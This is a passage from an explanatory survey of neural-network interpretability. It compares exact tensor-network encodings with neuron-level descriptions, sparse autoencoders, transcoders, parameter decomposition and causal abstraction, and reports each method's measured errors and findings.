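The running total in the three-input neuron is a bond index with a clear meaning, because we know what the chain has read so far and chose a version of the cores that keeps the count visible. A compressed weight matrix has neither advantage by default. To turn a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix into a tensor with more indices, we might split each neuron's number into two indices with 32 values each, which puts neurons 0 to 31 into one group. This grouping is arbitrary, because renumbering the neurons would change the groups and the bond indices between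 them without changing the original network's function.

Valverde and colleagues describe a related problem with images. Flattening an image into a list of pixels keeps neighbours in the same row together but puts neighbours in the same column far apart. A bond index is more likely to be meaningful if the inputs are in a meaningful order.

Valverde and colleagues also set out to identify which claims about tensor networks in machine learning rest mainly on small-scale evidence. The proposal to study bond indices is at an even earlier stage, as a research direction that has not yet produced a finding about large models.

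### Do neurons have readable meanings?

An exact encoding that copies a network's wiring includes the neurons' activations among its hidden variables, so we can interpret the encoding only if we can interpret the neurons. Until recently, most interpretability researchers thought interpreting the neurons was impossible.

Anthropic (2023) called the neuron an unnatural unit for human understanding because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. The best-known example is a neuron in an image model that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores them as overlapping patterns across many neurons. Researchers then have to untangle these patterns before they can study anything else. *NeuronScope* (2026) still assumes that many neurons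 are polysemantic, and uses several AI agents to separate and describe their meanings.

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argued that the field had misread the evidence. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations as two poles because they can have different roles. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. A 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

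Cammarata attributes the difference to better tools and better architectures. In the old image model, ordinary improvements to the architecture made 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret, without changing the model's size or training data. Many of the remaining mixtures can be traced to what the neuron detected earlier. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata also warns that the percentages depend on where we set the threshold for weak activations and on what we count as one thing.

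Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested whether short descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, can predict when those neurons fire. A judge model given a neuron's description could distinguish passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. The descriptions work best for strong activations, which also have most of the influence on the model. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Tigges and colleagues still found some truly polysemantic neurons.

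In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, 2026), Shone and Dunlap looked at both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The texts that activate this neuron cover unrelated topics, but its output is always the same name. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

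This is good news for an encoding that copies the wiring, but readable neurons don't make the whole encoding readable, for several reasons:

- A description that fits strong activations isn't exact. The encoding has a state for every activation, including the weak ones that Tigges and colleagues set to zero.
- Splitting a neuron with 100 inputs into small cores adds a running total after each input. A total after 50 inputs in an arbitrary order probably has no meaning at all.
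- A transformer also has a residual stream, a list of numbers for each token that every layer reads and adds to. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects compression by superposition in the residual stream, where the need for it is greater, even though she doesn't expect it in the neurons.

The number of neurons is another obstacle. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models have to keep on each token for their loss to rise by at most 2.9%. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Reading descriptions of 286,000 neurons at one per second would take more than three days for a single token. An explanation of one behaviour can be much shorter, because it doesn't have to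 account for everything else the model does.

### All inputs or the inputs that occur

Covering all inputs is essential if we want to rule something out. For understanding, it can get in the way.

Suppose a network stores three features, A, B and C, as directions 120° apart in a two-dimensional space. A later neuron detects A by taking the dot product of the stored vector with A's direction, which gives 1 for A but also −½ for each of B and C. If B and C never occur where this neuron matters, the −½ weights have no effect on real texts, but an exact description still has to include them.

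Two parts of a network that never interact on real data can have a large weight between them, which looks like an important connection. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) call such a weight an interference weight if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. In the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku, many of the weights between features went unused across millions of tokens. To study the problem, Turner and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer and used data to score each weight by how strongly it affects the outputs and whether it helps.

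Data can also settle which of several exact decompositions to use. A layer that passes on two numbers unchanged has the identity matrix as its weights, and we can write this matrix as a sum in at least two ways:

- One component passes on x0 and the other passes on x1.
- One component passes on the part of the input along (1, 1) and the other passes on the part along (1, −1).

If the actual inputs are always (1, 0) or (0, 1), the first decomposition needs one component per input and the second needs both. If they are always (1, 1) or (1, −1), the second needs one and the first needs both. The matrix is the same in both cases, so the weights alone can't determine which decomposition is simpler for the actual inputs. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) makes the same argument about weight matrices in general, and identifies the components a model uses from its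 activations.

But if we rely on data, we lose the guarantee for unusual inputs. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) raises this issue about the new results on neurons. People began reverse-engineering language models partly because the models can behave in unexpected and harmful ways in new situations. A neuron's description may fit ordinary text very well and still fail on the prompts that matter most to a safety researcher.

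### Exact first, simple later

Defenders of exact forms can accept most of these objections and reply that exactness is only the starting point. The exact form defines what we are trying to explain, and we can then simplify it step by step and measure the error of each step.

We can use singular values to estimate the error from truncating a tensor train. If a matrix has the singular values 10, 3 and 0.1, dropping the smallest one causes a relative error of about 1%. According to Valverde and colleagues, the total error grows with the sum of the squares of the values we drop. Each truncation gives the best approximation of its own matrix for a given bond dimension, but the result may not be the best approximation of the whole tensor.

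This is a good reply, but we can also measure the error of other methods by comparing them with the original network. The exact form adds an error measure over all inputs instead of a sample. This helps only if we can compute that measure and it relates to something we care about.

Bushnaq and colleagues have tried a version of this approach on an ordinary language model, without using tensor networks. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition, writes each weight matrix exactly as a sum of components, each a column vector times a row vector, plus a remainder. They train the components to try to make each token need only a few of them, so that the others can be switched off in any combination without changing the output.

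They applied the method to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. About 10,000 components were in use, of which the average token needed 205. The simplification had a clear cost:

| Version of the model | Loss |
|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 |
| All components, without the remainder | 2.72 |
| Only the components that each token needs | 2.94 |

A loss of 2.94 means that the simplified model gives the correct next token about 20% less probability on average. The original model had reached this loss after only 12% of its training. To test the components more strictly, Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the most damaging way to switch off the supposedly unnecessary ones. They measured how far the predictions moved with the KL divergence, which is 0 for identical predictions. It was 0.83 after 20 steps of this search and 25 after 160, so the method had not fully separated the necessary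 components from the rest. (Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that complete robustness would be desirable.)

The sum was exact, but a description short enough to study had a considerable error. Something similar may happen with tensor networks more complex than the χ-net for house numbers.

Another reply is to choose parts that people can understand before training, as in a Hybrid Logic Network, but then the network is understandable because people named its parts rather than because the decomposition is exact.

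### How the mainstream methods compare

The most widely used interpretability methods give up exactness at the start. They differ in what they replace with something simpler.

In 2024, OpenAI researchers replaced the activations of a single GPT-4 layer with the output of a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features. According to a result cited by Bushnaq and colleagues, GPT-4 then predicted text only about as well as it had after 10% of its training compute. The same measure gives 8% to 27% for their own method, depending on how they switch components off, although they decomposed the whole model rather than one layer. The comparison is rough because the two models are so different.

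Transcoders replace a computation instead of a list of activations. For an MLP layer, a transcoder takes the layer's input and learns to predict its output, using only a few features at a time. *Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, 2026) replaces all of GPT-2 this way, with separate transcoders for the MLP layers and for two parts of the attention layers. Once every part consists of features, we can follow a single prompt through the model and draw an attribution graph of which features contributed to which.

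Anthropic's researchers published the best-known examples in 2025. Their largest set of transcoders for an 18-layer test model predicted the same next token as the original model about half of the time. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) used attribution graphs to find that Claude 3.5 Haiku chooses rhyming words in advance when it writes a poem. The graphs gave the researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Each graph describes only one prompt, whereas an exact encoding of the network covers every input.

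New findings about neurons may make some of these replacements unnecessary. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as sparse autoencoders provide, and traced circuits directly through the neurons. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) used single neurons to detect harmful text. They generally did better than a search for keywords or similar texts, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons also steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

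Parameter decomposition works on the weights, which makes it the closest relative of the tensor approaches. Bushnaq and colleagues used their components to rewrite by hand how their small model predicts emotions. The method is harder to apply to large models. Cao and colleagues tested several decompositions on one weight matrix from each of three models. A judge model saw four texts on which a component fires and one text from another component, and had to find the odd one out. Guessing gives a score of 20%:

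| Model | Method of Cao and colleagues | Adversarial parameter decomposition |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 68% | 37% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 62% | 20% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 57% | 22% |

Cao and colleagues tied each component to a feature in the activations and trained it to reproduce the matrix's output instead of the whole model's. In GPT-2 small, they recovered parts of a known circuit for predicting who receives something in a sentence with two names. Removing two of these components from the weights made the corresponding attention pattern much weaker.

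Causal abstraction instead starts with an algorithm that a person already understands. Suppose we think a network adds three numbers by summing the first two and then adding the third. We run it on 1, 2, 3 and on 4, 5, 6, then copy the activations that we think hold the sum of the first two numbers from the second run into the first. If we are right, the first run's output should change from 6 to 9 + 3 = 12. The error is the share of such swaps for which the algorithm predicts the network's output incorrectly. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) used causal abstraction to study how a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters tracks what the characters in a story believe.

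*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) proves that, under reasonable assumptions, we can match any network to any algorithm if we allow arbitrarily complicated translations between activations and variables. In the paper's experiments, language models with random weights that couldn't do the task still matched an algorithm in 100% of swaps. As with exact encodings, a perfect match is informative only if the description is also simple.

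The table compares these methods with the two kinds of exact tensor network:

| Method | What it approximates | Measured error | Used on | What it has found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basis encoding | Nothing, unless someone first rounds the network | None for the encoded model | Small examples, such as a 4 × 4 Sudoku | Solutions and certain conclusions, but no mechanism in a trained network |
| Polynomial network | Nothing, if the network was polynomial from the start | None until someone drops directions | Single layers of models with up to 335 million parameters | Strokes in digits, a circuit for "not bad" |
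| Sparse autoencoder | The activations of a layer | GPT-4 falls back to the level of 10% of its training compute | One layer of GPT-4 | Features that people can name |
| Transcoders and attribution graphs | Layers, for one prompt at a time | Same next token about half of the time in an 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Rhymes chosen in advance |
| Parameter decomposition | The model's behaviour with few active components | Loss of 2.94 instead of 2.71 | A whole model with 67 million parameters, one matrix of Qwen-3-8B | Parts of known circuits, components that people can edit |
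| Causal abstraction | The network, by a proposed algorithm | Share of wrongly predicted swaps, which can be 0% even for random networks | A model with 70 billion parameters | How a model tracks beliefs in a story |
| Neurons without a replacement | The model, without weak activations | Loss 2.9% higher with 7.8% of expert activations | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Short descriptions that predict when neurons fire |

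The exact methods in the table introduce no error, but the models they are applied to are tiny by current standards. When the approximate methods are applied to large models, the analysis is usually limited to something narrower, such as one layer, one prompt or one task.

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) reported that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted its focus away from fully decomposing models and towards problems that matter for safety in the near term, such as finding out what a model was "thinking" when it did something harmful. An approximate method can be good enough for that, because researchers have a specific event to explain and other evidence to check the explanation against. To show that a model contains no harmful mechanism, they would need a complete description of the model and the ability to recognise a harmful mechanism in it.
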